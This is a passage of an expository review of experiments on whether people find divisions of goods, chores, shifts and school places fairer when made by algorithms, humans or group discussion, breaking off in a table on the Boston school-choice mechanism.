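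A website that shows people only part of the division could therefore seem fairer than taking turns because of what it hides, not because of who chose the items. But in the study that asked about acceptable shares, people who saw everyone's treasure were more likely to accept their own than people who saw only their own. Perhaps hiding one attractive item prevents envy, while hiding everything others received leads people to suspect that they got much less.

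### The same items, picked or computed

The pirates' treasures were already divided, so neither study could show whether people would have liked them better if they had picked the items themselves. The article on hidden items lists attitudes to procedural and distributive fairness among the questions for future research. A limited search for work since 2024 found no experiment in which some people picked their items and others received the same items from a program.

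The gift certificate experiment may already contain a rough version of this test. Each pair divided the same six certificates in seven ways, so some pairs probably reached the same split both by taking turns and by a computed procedure. Comparing the two ratings from each of these pairs would hold the people, the certificates and the split constant. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin did not report this comparison.

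It would have weaknesses. Any payments would have to be left out of the ratings, and a student who reached the same split twice might just repeat the first rating. The pairs would also be a selected group, because taking turns always gives each student three certificates, while the computed procedures do so only when the students' preferences allow it.

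## An algorithm's division compared with group discussion

People who share out chores or snacks mostly talk it over, rather than using a website or a fixed order of turns. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, compared discussion with Spliddit, the website that computes a division from the preferences people type in. Discussion has no set steps, so it isn't a distributed algorithm, but it does let people make the division themselves. The comparison is therefore some of the closest evidence available on Hosseini's question.

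### Complaints about a computed division

Lee and Baykal ran two studies at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first, 55 people used the website in groups of two to five. Twelve divided the rooms and rent of an imaginary apartment, 11 divided imaginary chores, and 24 divided real snacks. The other eight divided the credit for a guessing game, and that split determined their shares of a $10 prize. About half of the participants could discuss their preferences before typing them in.

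On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of their own result at 5.04 on average and the fairness of the whole group's result at 4.95. Of the participants, 30% rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's result 4 or lower. Lee and Baykal describe these people as finding the results "less than fair", but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of them may have had no strong opinion. Every group used Spliddit, so the ratings can't show whether another procedure would have done better.

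In the interviews, about two thirds of the participants said that a division was fair only if everyone got similar amounts of food or work, even if an unequal one matched people's preferences. One person who had received more than the others said that this was nice, "but it's also not fair". The students in Montreal who divided gift certificates felt much the same way about getting three each.

This complaint may have been more common because of the rule Spliddit used at the time. The groups met in November and December 2015, a few months before Spliddit replaced its original rule for goods, which could give three of five equal items to one person.

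People also had trouble turning their preferences into numbers. For chores, they compared each one with the same randomly chosen chore and entered how many times they would do one to avoid the other. Some gave extreme answers, such as cooking ten times to avoid dusting once, which skewed the division for the whole group. Others tried to answer strategically but couldn't predict what the rest of the group would enter. For snacks, everyone had the same number of points to distribute, although some cared little about snacks and would have let a keener person have more. One man wanted to know why other people preferred certain things before he decided how much to give up, but he couldn't find this out through Spliddit.

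But many participants liked having a program decide. Nine thought that Spliddit was fairer because it was objective. One said that people who try to be fair still have their own interests in mind, "But the computer doesn't." Fourteen valued it for avoiding awkward conversations, such as telling a teammate that they did less of the work. Seven, however, said that a discussion would have allowed more compromise. Even so, people in the second study clearly favoured discussion.

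### Real chores

In that study, 103 people imagined coming home from a vacation to a messy kitchen just before a party. The chores were real and included washing eleven dishes, mopping the floor, sorting trash and sorting 80 academic papers scattered over a table. In 16 sessions, the group typed its preferences into Spliddit without talking. In the other 17, the group had ten minutes to agree on a division. Everyone rated the division before starting work and again afterwards, and the two sets of ratings did not differ.

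People rated the fairness of their own chores at 6.00 after a discussion and 4.76 after using Spliddit. The gap was larger for the group's division as a whole, but its size is unclear because of a misprint. Lee and Baykal report an average of 6 after discussion and "M=4 (SE=4.31)" after Spliddit, but a standard error of 4.31 is impossible on a seven-point scale.

The reported test statistic, F = 29.6, helps recover the right number. When a test compares two groups, the square root of F is the gap between their averages divided by the standard error of that gap. If both averages have a standard error of 0.22, the figure printed for discussion, the gap is about 1.7 and the average after Spliddit is about 4.31. So the printed 4.31 is almost certainly this average, put in the wrong place. The same method gives a gap of 1.22 for people's own chores, very close to the published 1.24.

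The analysis accounted for people in the same group influencing each other, and the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. However, Lee and Baykal do not say whether they chose at random which sessions would use Spliddit.

### Who likes discussion best

Lee and Baykal expected discussion to appeal most to people with interpersonal power, or influence over others in a group. They measured this by asking participants whether they tend to lead discussions and whether they are less influential than other people. Participants with little interpersonal power rated the group's division about equally fair under both methods, while those with a lot rated it noticeably fairer after a discussion. Power made no reliable difference to how people rated their own chores.

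Lee and Baykal also expected people who knew how to program to be more comfortable with Spliddit, but participants who knew more about programming tended to consider their own chores less fair when Spliddit had assigned them. They suggest that these participants may have expected to control the result through their inputs and been disappointed, or may have known more about what algorithms get wrong.

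Neither result is strong. The p-value was .05 for power and .07 for programming, and Lee and Baykal tested both traits against both ratings, for four tests in total. Even if neither trait mattered, four independent tests would produce at least one result at the .05 level about 19% of the time. Participants also answered the questions about power at the end of the session, so someone who had just led a successful discussion might have reported having more power.

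The interviews suggest that assertive people had an advantage. One participant who took charge early said, "I was able to get my pick of tasks". Another kept quiet while others chose, then took the dishes because they were still available and seemed better than sorting trash. Quiet people may have lost little, since those with low power didn't rate discussion as less fair than Spliddit. But a group can't assume that discussion will make a division seem fairer to everyone.

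### The chance to change a computed division

A group can combine a program with discussion. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, let people change the allocation Spliddit had proposed after they saw it. They call this ability outcome control.

They recruited 71 people through a university website and campus flyers and put them in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 apiece, which participants kept. Everyone went through the same three phases and rated the division at the end of each:

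1. Result: participants typed in their points without talking, and then saw who would get what.
2. Explanation: a diagram described the program's standards of fairness step by step. A table then showed how many points each person had given each item, who had received it, and what everybody's share added up to.
3. Revision: each person could move items around on a screen and watch the totals change. The group then talked, and could agree on a different division.

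Lee and colleagues report the ratings separately for people who found the result fair at first (a 6 or 7) and people who gave it 5 or less. Combining the two gives the averages for everyone:

| | Result | Explanation | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share: first rated fair (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share: first rated less fair (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share: everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
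| Whole division: first rated fair (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Whole division: first rated less fair (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Whole division: everyone | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

After the explanation, ratings fell among people who had found the result fair and rose among the rest. Regression to the mean would have caused some of this even without the explanation. The averages for everyone avoid this problem, and they show that the explanation changed ratings little, while the revision phase raised them by 0.8 points for people's own shares and 0.9 for the whole division.

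The explanation had a small effect on average, but some participants reacted strongly. One had felt sorry for a man who received two unappealing items, until the table showed how much he wanted them. But 30 participants objected when they saw that shares were worth very different numbers of points. Fifteen had received their first choice and thought less of the division when they learned they had done better than others. Eight disagreed with the rule. One of them would have tried to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest totals, whereas Spliddit maximizes their product.

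The explanation also led twelve people to blame a bad result on whoever had typed in the points, rather than on the program. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". The program still seems partly to blame. Some participants had spread their points widely and others had put nearly all of them on one or two items, so people with similar tastes could end up with quite different shares.

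### Why revising might help

Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the division. People in the other 18 groups ended with the same items they started with, so a better share can't explain any rise in their ratings. Lee and colleagues say that participants considered the division fair whether or not their group had changed it, but they don't give separate ratings for the two kinds of group.

A rough calculation supports them. Five groups of average size would contain about 15 people. To produce the whole rise in ratings of people's own shares, those 15 people would each have had to raise their rating by nearly four points, for example from 3 to almost 7. Some of the rise surely came from groups that left the division alone, unless the five groups were much larger than average.

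Seventeen participants said they had tried and failed to improve on the program's division. This is a sensible reason to think more highly of the division. Someone who sees a bad share may suppose that the program missed a better one, and a few minutes of moving items around can correct that belief.

But other causes could have raised the ratings. The phases always came in the same order, and no group skipped one, so we can't tell what would have happened if people had waited and answered the same questions a third time. Some participants may have noticed that the researchers had given them more and more to work with, and thought their ratings ought to improve. The revision phase also combined the power to change the division with a friendly conversation. Researchers could separate the two by letting one group revise without talking and another talk without revising.

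The program's numbers sometimes stopped people from revising the division. In one group, a participant who had received a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, and that person was happy to accept. After a third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, the recipient felt uncomfortable and the group left the division as it was. Seven people found it hard to complain about their shares because the table showed that they had received something they rated highly.

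### What discussion adds

The chore results don't establish that people prefer distributed procedures, because the groups that talked also got different divisions from the groups that used Spliddit, perhaps better ones. In nine of the 17 discussion sessions, people described splitting up the bigger jobs, such as the papers. In 12 sessions, people took account of skill or experience. For example, a participant who had worked in kitchens volunteered to make lemonade because he could juice lemons quickly. Participants told Spliddit which chores they preferred, not which they were good at. If Spliddit had produced the same assignments as the discussions, people might have rated them just as highly.

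People who talked also learned what the others wanted, which Spliddit kept private. Knowing this could have made the division seem fairer, but probably not by itself. In the 2019 study, the explanation showed everybody's preferences in full and barely changed the average ratings. In Hosseini and colleagues' study of imaginary pirates, participants who could see what the treasures were worth to the other pirates were less likely to call their own share acceptable than participants who knew only their own values.

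In a discussion, though, people can give reasons for their preferences as well as numbers. One participant in the 2019 study immediately thought someone should have a certain snack after learning that she wanted it for a flight. Forty-five people said that talking had helped them understand the others' preferences more deeply.

Talking also gives people a chance to be generous. In 12 of the 17 discussion sessions, at least one person described making a compromise for the group. One woman didn't get the item she most wanted, but she was pleased when another participant offered her two others in compensation, even though she didn't want them. Group-value theory would predict this, since the offer showed her that she mattered to the group.

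Taking turns has only some of these features. People choose for themselves and can see what the others choose, but they don't have to give reasons, can't split a big job in two and can't easily make up for somebody's bad luck. The discussions in seven sessions resembled turn-taking, though the order depended on who spoke up first. A few people volunteered for particular chores and the rest divided what was left. Lee and Baykal don't report whether these groups found their divisions fairer than other groups did.

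Participants in the discussions often took volunteering as proof that a division was fair. Fourteen assumed the others were content with their chores because they had agreed to them. This isn't always a safe assumption. One person took the dishes because nobody else was likely to volunteer. The last person to pick in round robin also gets whatever is left, and the others may be just as wrong to think this person is satisfied.

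The 2019 study arguably supports the use of centralised algorithms. Eighteen of the 23 groups kept the program's division when they could have replaced it, and participants ended up rating their own shares at 6.00, the same as after the discussions about chores. Chores and snacks are too different for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that people will readily accept a program's division if they have a real chance to change it, a chance that taking turns doesn't usually give them.

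### Overvaluing what one has made

The IKEA effect offers another explanation. *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) had people assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. Participants valued their own amateurish work about as highly as experts' work, and expected others to do the same. The effect faded when they failed to finish or took apart what they had built. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) also found the effect, and suggests that a feeling of ownership causes it.

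People who have spent ten minutes working out a division might overvalue it in the same way. This would explain why participants with more interpersonal power especially liked divisions that came from discussion, since they had probably done more to shape them. But more effort doesn't always strengthen the IKEA effect. According to *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023), Marsh and others found that extra effort made no difference among five- and six-year-olds, and that feelings of ownership alone could not explain why the children valued their own work more.

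The IKEA effect fits some of the other evidence poorly. People who overvalue their work should think they did well, but one participant who had volunteered for a hard chore admitted to getting "the short end of the stick." The participant still called the result fair, because it was nobody's fault, and accepted responsibility for it.

The effect is harder to apply to the groups that kept Spliddit's division, because their members had made nothing new. Many had tried other arrangements and abandoned them, which is a little like building a Lego set and taking it apart, so the effect should have been weak. But they did finish agreeing on a division, and they may have felt that it had become theirs.

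An experimenter could test this by asking outsiders to judge the same divisions after hearing the groups' full discussions without taking part. If the outsiders rated the divisions as highly as the groups did, the groups' ratings would probably reflect good divisions or good reasons. If the outsiders rated them much lower, the groups may have been overvaluing their own work.

Even if the IKEA effect explains the whole difference, people would still perceive a division as fairer when they had made it themselves. The effect is an alternative to respect and control as an explanation for that judgement. But it would make the judgement a less useful guide to which procedure is better, because people would be just as fond of a bad division they had made themselves.

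### Shift schedules and AI facilitators

Neither study seems to have a published replication. When Hosseini and colleagues reviewed this research in 2025, they cited both but no attempt to repeat them. The samples were small, the groups consisted almost entirely of strangers, and little was at stake, so the results are best treated as early evidence.

In the closest follow-up, *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, which is about hospitals and care homes, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) asked 51 healthcare workers in Germany and Austria to imagine that they and a co-worker wanted the same day off. Each participant judged 18 such conflicts. For some, a scheduling system always made the decision. For others, the system prompted the two workers to decide together. Both versions used the same set of winners and reasons, so better outcomes can't explain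 a difference between them, though they might in the chores study.

Participants rated the joint decisions at 4.84 out of 7 for fairness and the system's decisions at 4.33. This half-point gap is less than half as large as the one for people's own chores, as one would expect if better divisions accounted for part of the advantage of discussion. But the gap may also be smaller because people react less strongly to imagined conflicts than to real work. Uhde and colleagues report the gap as significant at the .05 level, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about .075 unless they had decided beforehand to look for a difference in only one direction.

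The reason for the decision mattered at least as much. Decisions based on need, such as a doctor's appointment, averaged 5.06, while those that rewarded a worker's past efforts averaged 4.11. In the story, the two workers always agreed on joint decisions, but real co-workers may not, and they may dislike having to explain themselves. In an earlier interview for the same project, a nurse said she didn't want to tell everybody why she needed to swap a shift. She might prefer to give her reasons to a program, like the participants who were glad Spliddit spared them an awkward conversation.

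Newer AI systems can take part in the discussion itself. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide $7,200 of real donations among charities. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group held three five-minute discussions. A large language model, which made none of the decisions, summarised the conversation in one discussion and asked probing questions in another, and the third had no facilitator.

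Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed to include everyone. But when they rated each discussion just after it ended, they were no more satisfied with a facilitator than without one (4.5 out of 5 in every version) and felt no more heard (4.4 with either facilitator, 4.5 without). They also didn't share the talking more equally when they had a facilitator. The ratings had little room to rise, but the mismatch suggests that asking people which procedure they liked best may not be enough to measure perceived fairness.

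The facilitators also seem to have affected how groups divided the money. Groups gave a women's charity 5.5 percentage points less when the model asked questions, and 3.8 points less when it summarised, than when they talked alone. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but they suspect from the transcripts that the model made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them. If so, a group can reach a decision by discussion and regard it as its own without noticing how much a program contributed to it. MacCoun's comparison of believed and actual influence would be useful here too.

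## Whether people object to central control or to machines

When groups at Carnegie Mellon divided real chores, people rated their own chores about 1.2 points fairer (out of 7) after a discussion than after using Spliddit. Spliddit took the decision away from the group and gave it to a computer. People may dislike having anyone decide for them, or they may only dislike having a computer do it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, cite the chores study as evidence that people prefer human decisions to algorithmic ones, but it could just as well show that people prefer their own decisions to anybody else's.

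Central control and the use of machines can vary separately. Each cell of this table gives a way to divide Hosseini's four items by round robin, then lists the subjects that experiments have covered. All four ways could leave person 2 with item D.

| | Humans decide | Machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker for everyone | A neutral friend collects the point values and works out the turns on paper. Experiments: police searches, school places, refugee placement, personnel decisions, warehouse tasks, redistributed earnings | A website works out the turns. Experiments: the same six subjects, plus computed divisions of chores, snacks, gift certificates and days off |
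| The participants | The three people pick for themselves. Experiments: chores by discussion, gift certificates by turns, days off by agreement | Each person has a program of their own that picks for them. Experiments: none of these |

Comparing the rows would show whether people mind central control, and comparing the columns would show whether they mind machines. The experiments on chores, gift certificates and days off compared the bottom left cell with the top right one, so they changed both factors at once.

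Some research on disputes compares the two cells on the left, with mixed results. Students slightly favoured settling disputes themselves, while people with real lawsuits preferred a third party. Online auction sites are a familiar example of the empty cell, since they bid on a buyer's behalf up to a limit the buyer sets. Most of the other evidence compares the two cells at the top, where somebody or something else decides.

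### The same decision from a person or a machine

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) suggests that workers don't always resent having a machine in charge, though people can tolerate low pay without thinking it fair. Older studies asked about fairness directly, and their results conflict.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had 1,598 people in the United States read about three public decisions: where police should search everyone for weapons, which students a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each person read about one of four procedures, applied to all three decisions:

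- Human only: an official or a board studies the case and decides.
- Human with algorithm: the official consults an algorithm but always studies the case too.
- Mostly algorithm: the official usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes studies the case.
- Algorithm only: the algorithm decides, and nobody can override it.

People rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning any results.

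| | Human only | Human with algorithm | Mostly algorithm | Algorithm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.30 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

The algorithm alone received the lowest rating overall, but only a quarter of a point below the human alone, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. People preferred an official who used an algorithm and checked its work. They rated an official who mostly followed the algorithm about as fair as one who never used it.

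People rated decisions by a police officer as no fairer than decisions by a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that abuses such as the murder of George Floyd had lowered trust in the police. Humans were rated furthest above machines for school admissions, where a board made the decision instead of one official, so some people may have been responding to the board.

People expected the algorithm to be about as accurate as the human, and its disadvantage hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for expected accuracy, so fear of mistakes doesn't explain much of that disadvantage. A better explanation may be that nobody could override the algorithm, whereas the officials in the other versions all had discretion. People might have objected just as much to an official who had to follow a rigid rulebook.

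*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result from a 15-day experiment with the retailer Alibaba in a Chinese warehouse, where workers collect listed items from the shelves. Half of the workers got their lists from a machine and half from a person, but the same rule set the lists for both groups. Workers who got their lists from the machine thought the process was fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and picked items 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers confirmed the main results.

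UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the first experiment included only 50 workers, who had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. Scanning a barcode for the next list was much like that, but having a person hand out lists was new, and that person seemed to have power over everyone's workload. No group kept using the pile, so workers may have been pleased by the machine or annoyed by the new distributor. But Americans who only imagined doing the job also thought the machine was fairer, and they had no old routine to miss.

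### What a machine leaves out

People usually consider a decision about someone's career less fair when an algorithm makes it than when a human makes the same decision. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found this for personnel decisions in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a larger one with 1,654 people in an organisation. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found that people in the role of job applicants thought recruitment by an algorithm was less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not the humans had an algorithm to help them.

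Newman and colleagues call their explanation reductionism. People think an algorithm turns their qualities into numbers without taking context into account. Suppose an employee's sales fell in the months when she was training three new colleagues. She may expect that a manager would allow for the training but a formula would not. By Leventhal's criteria, the formula might do well on consistency and freedom from bias but badly on accuracy, because it uses incomplete information. Newman and colleagues mention that Google's engineers rejected algorithms for hiring and promotion even though management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate.

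Reductionism can explain why warehouse workers felt differently. One list of twenty items is much like another, and a worker's personality has little to do with who should get it. A 2021 study by Rosanna Nagtegaal, described by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, fits this explanation. Public employees thought that human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and that algorithmic decisions were fairer for simpler tasks.

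It explains the results on police, schools and refugees less well, since people in those studies expected the algorithm to be as accurate as the human and still rated it lower. But they were judging how accurately it would predict risk or the chance of success. Someone could trust an algorithm to predict graduation rates and still think it would overlook what was unusual about one applicant.

Dividing furniture falls somewhere between warehouse lists and promotions. A program that collects only point values can record that someone gave the desk 60 points, but not that she works from home and her roommate doesn't. A neutral friend who collected only point values would miss this too. If people object because their reasons are left out, they should object to the friend's division as well, and a program that let them explain their reasons might satisfy them.

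That possibility was remote when most of these studies took place. The warehouse experiment dates from 2019, the personnel study from 2020 and the study of public decisions from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. People then probably pictured a scoring formula. Someone who now uses a chatbot every day might expect a program to understand a paragraph about working from home, but might still feel that nobody had really listened.

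### Suspicion of human bias

A machine can also seem fairer because people distrust the human alternative. Earlier findings on AI managers are mixed, according to the 2025 study of pay, but in some experiments workers were more productive under AI when they valued its consistency and impartiality, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. In a 2021 experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser, cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the city's police department employed too few Black people.

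Suspicion may also explain why two studies of admissions disagree. People in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study thought a school board was fairer than an algorithm, but students in a 2020 survey by Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues thought an algorithm was fairer and less biased than a university's admissions committee. The students may have had more reason to think about how a committee might treat them. In terms of the relational model of authority, a machine's greater neutrality could make up for its weaker recognition of people's standing.

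The most careful test of this idea found little support for it. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had participants, nearly all of them students, earn tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a logic puzzle). They then paired the participants and let them choose who would redistribute each pair's tokens. One option was a stranger who had no stake in the result and was told only to make a fair decision. The other was an algorithm based on a survey of 506 people. If 76% of them would have left a certain inequality alone, the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same. When the two participants disagreed, one of the two options was picked at random.

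Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time. To give the stranger a possible reason for favouritism, the researchers told some pairs and their decision-makers which of two paintings each person preferred, a trivial difference that can still make people favour their own side. These participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time, and those who had reason to fear discrimination chose it no more often than those who might gain from it.

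Knowing about the paintings lowered the fairness ratings by about a third of a point out of 7. Participants seem to have noticed the risk of bias but not to have changed their choices because of it. But a taste in paintings is a weak reason to expect bias, and the result provides little evidence about people who distrust the police.

Another possible reason participants chose the algorithm is that it represented the views of several hundred people, while the alternative was one unknown person with unknown ideas about fairness. Chugunova and Luhan doubt this explanation, because participants who disliked risk were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm. But someone can prefer the judgment of many people to that of one without being especially averse to risk.

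### Choosing the machine and rating it lower

Most participants chose the algorithm, but they rated its decisions slightly less fair than the stranger's, by about a quarter of a point, after adjustment for how each decision affected their tokens. Getting the decision-maker they had chosen didn't raise their ratings, and neither did having a choice, which the researchers tested by adding groups that had none.

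The evidence for the quarter-point gap is weak. That figure comes from comparing each participant's own ratings of human and algorithmic decisions. An analysis that also compared different participants with each other found a gap about half as large, small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) reported that participants judged human and algorithmic decisions equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithmic ones.

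Consistency mattered much more. Participants rated inconsistent decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm made them. For example, a decision might let one player keep all the tokens she earned from the puzzle, because she earned them, but take away half of what the other player earned by counting. No common principle of fairness supports doing both. The algorithm made such decisions more often (13% of the time, against 3% for humans) because it treated luck, effort and talent separately. By a rough calculation, this lowered its average rating by another 0.14 points, which a better program could avoid.

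Participants tolerated decisions that followed a different principle from their own, as long as the decision-maker applied it consistently. This is encouraging for methods such as round robin and maximum Nash welfare, which follow one rule throughout. Consistency may help less if people can't see the rule, as in the snack study, where some participants objected to unequal point totals that the program's rule had produced.

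The results on redistribution and on public decisions give a rough idea of how much of the chores result comes from dislike of machines. Both suggest that a machine scores about a quarter of a point lower than a human on a seven-point scale when either one decides for everyone. If the same difference applied to the chores, it would explain about a fifth of the gap between discussion and Spliddit for people's own chores, and a smaller share of the gap for the whole division. It would explain about half of the half-point gap in the study of co-workers who wanted the same day off.

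An objection to central control could explain much of the rest, but so could the better divisions that people reached by talking. The quarter point may not apply to chores at all, because assigning someone to mop a floor is more like handing out warehouse lists than admitting students, and the machine had the advantage in the warehouse.

### Appeals, explanations and human checks

An authority can also keep the decision and give people some control over it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three ways to do this with 267 people, who read about a bank's algorithm rejecting a loan application from a fictional customer called Kim. The researchers randomly varied:

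- Explanation: whether Kim learned how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result.
- Human oversight: whether a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- Contestability: whether Kim had no appeal, could send objections and new information back to the same system, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide again from the original information.

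The explanation made the information Kim received seem fairer, and both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Oversight had no detectable effect on either. If anything, people thought adding an employee made the process slightly less consistent and more open to bias.

The appeal back to the same system did about as well as the appeal to a human, so people seem to have cared more about whether Kim could contest the decision than about who would hear the appeal. But they rated the human review as more ethical, and when asked what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 wanted more human involvement. Another 39 praised the algorithm for removing human bias.

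Part of the effect of appeals is true almost by definition. The rating of procedural fairness averaged answers to seven questions, one of which was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the answers to that question changed the most. Appeals also improved ratings of Kim's voice, but not by enough to make them positive. On a scale from −3 to 3, the averages were:

| | Kim's voice | Kim's influence on the outcome |
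|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Appeal to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Appeal to a human | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The hiring study by Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people value an appeal, but its job seekers strongly preferred systems in which a human made the decision. The bank employee had a much smaller role, only checking doubtful cases. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did find that occasional human involvement made a procedure seem fairer than no involvement, but only by 0.2 points. Yurrita and colleagues designed their study to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed one that small.

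Even if Kim's appeal succeeds, the bank still makes the decision, whereas the groups in the snack study could change Spliddit's division themselves. If people mainly object to central control, being able to revise a division should reassure them more than being able to appeal it, whether a person or a program proposed it. None of these experiments compared revision with appeal.

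## School assignment rules that reward strategy

Some groups could revise Spliddit's division after the program finished. A centralised procedure can also give people a role beforehand, if they can gain by thinking carefully about what to report. Some cities have used school assignment rules that work this way, and experiments suggest that some people consider these rules fairer because of this.

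### Two ways to fill three schools

When a school has more applicants than places, the district needs an order of priority. The order may depend on test scores, a lottery or whether a child has a sibling at the school. Families submit a ranked list of schools, and a program assigns the places.

One method is serial dictatorship:

1. The student with the highest priority gets the first school on their list.
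2. The student with the next highest priority gets whichever school they listed highest among those with places left.
3. The program goes down the order in the same way until everyone has a place.

This is a single round of round robin in which a program picks for the students. The program reads a student's list only when that student's turn comes, and then assigns the highest-ranked school on it that still has room, so nobody can gain by ranking schools dishonestly. Economists call a rule with this property strategy-proof.

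The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools used until 2005, works differently:

1. Every student applies to the first school on their list. Each school admits applicants in order of priority until it is full and rejects the rest. These places are final.
2. Every rejected student applies to the second school on their list, and schools with places left fill them in the same way.
3. The rounds continue until everyone has a place.

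Because the places are final, a school can fill up with students who listed it as their first choice before a student with higher priority applies. Suppose three students have priority in the order 1, 2, 3, and all prefer school A to B and B to C. Each school has one place.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, honest lists | A | B | C |
| Boston mechanism, honest lists | A | B | C |
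| Boston mechanism, student 3 lists B first | A | C | B |
| Boston mechanism, students 2 and 3 list B first | A | B | C |

In the third row, student 2 honestly lists A first and loses it to student 1. By then student 3 has taken B, so student 2 ends up at C. Student 2 has justified envy, because student 2 wants B and has higher priority for it than student 3.

Serial dictatorship prevents justified envy but not ordinary envy. As *Random Serial Dictatorship is $\sqrt{2}$-Envy-Free* (2026) points out, if everyone wants the same thing, everyone else envies whoever chooses first. Student 3 envies both other students but has no priority over either.

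In the last row, student 2 is as shrewd as student 3, and the Boston mechanism assigns the same places as serial dictatorship. A student therefore gains from strategic skill only when another student fails to use it.

### Why Boston changed its rule

In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace the mechanism. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found that some parents had strategised well and others badly. *Fairness in Matching Markets* (König, Kübler and colleagues, 2021) quotes a memo in which Superintendent Thomas Payzant argued that a strategy-proof rule would reduce the harm to "parents who do not strategize or do not strategize well".

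Boston switched to deferred acceptance, in which schools admit students only provisionally. If student 3 lists school B first, B holds the place for student 3 until student 2 applies, then gives it to student 2. When every school ranks students in the same order, deferred acceptance gives students the same places as serial dictatorship. New York and Chicago also dropped rules like Boston's old one, and England banned such rules in 2007.

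Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, adds that families who strategise well are likely to be affluent, and in many countries they can buy advice. He cites an experiment by Basteck and Mantovani in which participants with lower cognitive ability earned less under the Boston mechanism and were assigned to low-ranked schools more often.

Not every honest family is harmed, though. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) proves that in large markets where many students share the same priority, many honest students prefer their results under the Boston mechanism, and many others prefer their results under deferred acceptance.

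A strategy-proof rule doesn't guarantee honest lists either. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, a post on a research blog, describes an experiment in which justified envy persisted under such a rule because people still tried to outguess it. In Hermstrüwer's own experiment, only about 30% of assignments under deferred acceptance were free of justified envy when students knew only the rules. When he told students only that strategising would never help them, all assignments were free of it. A city that changes its rule without explaining why honesty is safe may remove less unfairness than it expects.

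Some school administrators still prefer the Boston mechanism because it gives more children the school they listed first. In the third row of the table, two of the three students do, compared with one under serial dictatorship. One of the two is student 3, who listed B first even though it was not their real first choice. But administrators told Kloosterman and Troyan (2023), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, that parents dislike getting a school they ranked low.

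Kloosterman and Troyan tested this idea with objects that participants could take home. People first said what various objects were worth to them. They then ranked five, including a backpack, a water bottle and a mug, received one through either the Boston mechanism or serial dictatorship in a random order, and valued it again. Under serial dictatorship, people who got the object they had listed first valued it $2.87 more on average than before, while those who got the one they had listed last valued it $0.69 less. Under the Boston mechanism, the average rise for the object listed first was only about $0.60, and the average changes showed no clear pattern by rank, although a regression did find a link between the two.

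The evidence is therefore weakest for the rule that the administrators were defending. That evidence also has another possible explanation. Someone who came to like the backpack more after first valuing it would probably both list it higher and give it a higher value the second time, even if the ranking had no effect.

### Paying to vote for the Boston mechanism

Payzant assumed that skill at ranking schools strategically shouldn't decide who gets a place. König and colleagues tested whether other people agree by letting participants choose between the Boston mechanism and an assignment that followed the order of priority, without preference lists.

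Groups of eight "students" competed for places at five schools. A place at school A paid €12, B paid €10, C paid €8, D paid €6 and E paid €4. A and B had one place each and the others had two. To make sure that some students would list honestly, the researchers filled in honest lists for students 2 and 3. The other six could list the schools in any order. If they all did this as well as possible, the payments would be:

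| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Students 5 and 6 | Students 7 and 8 |
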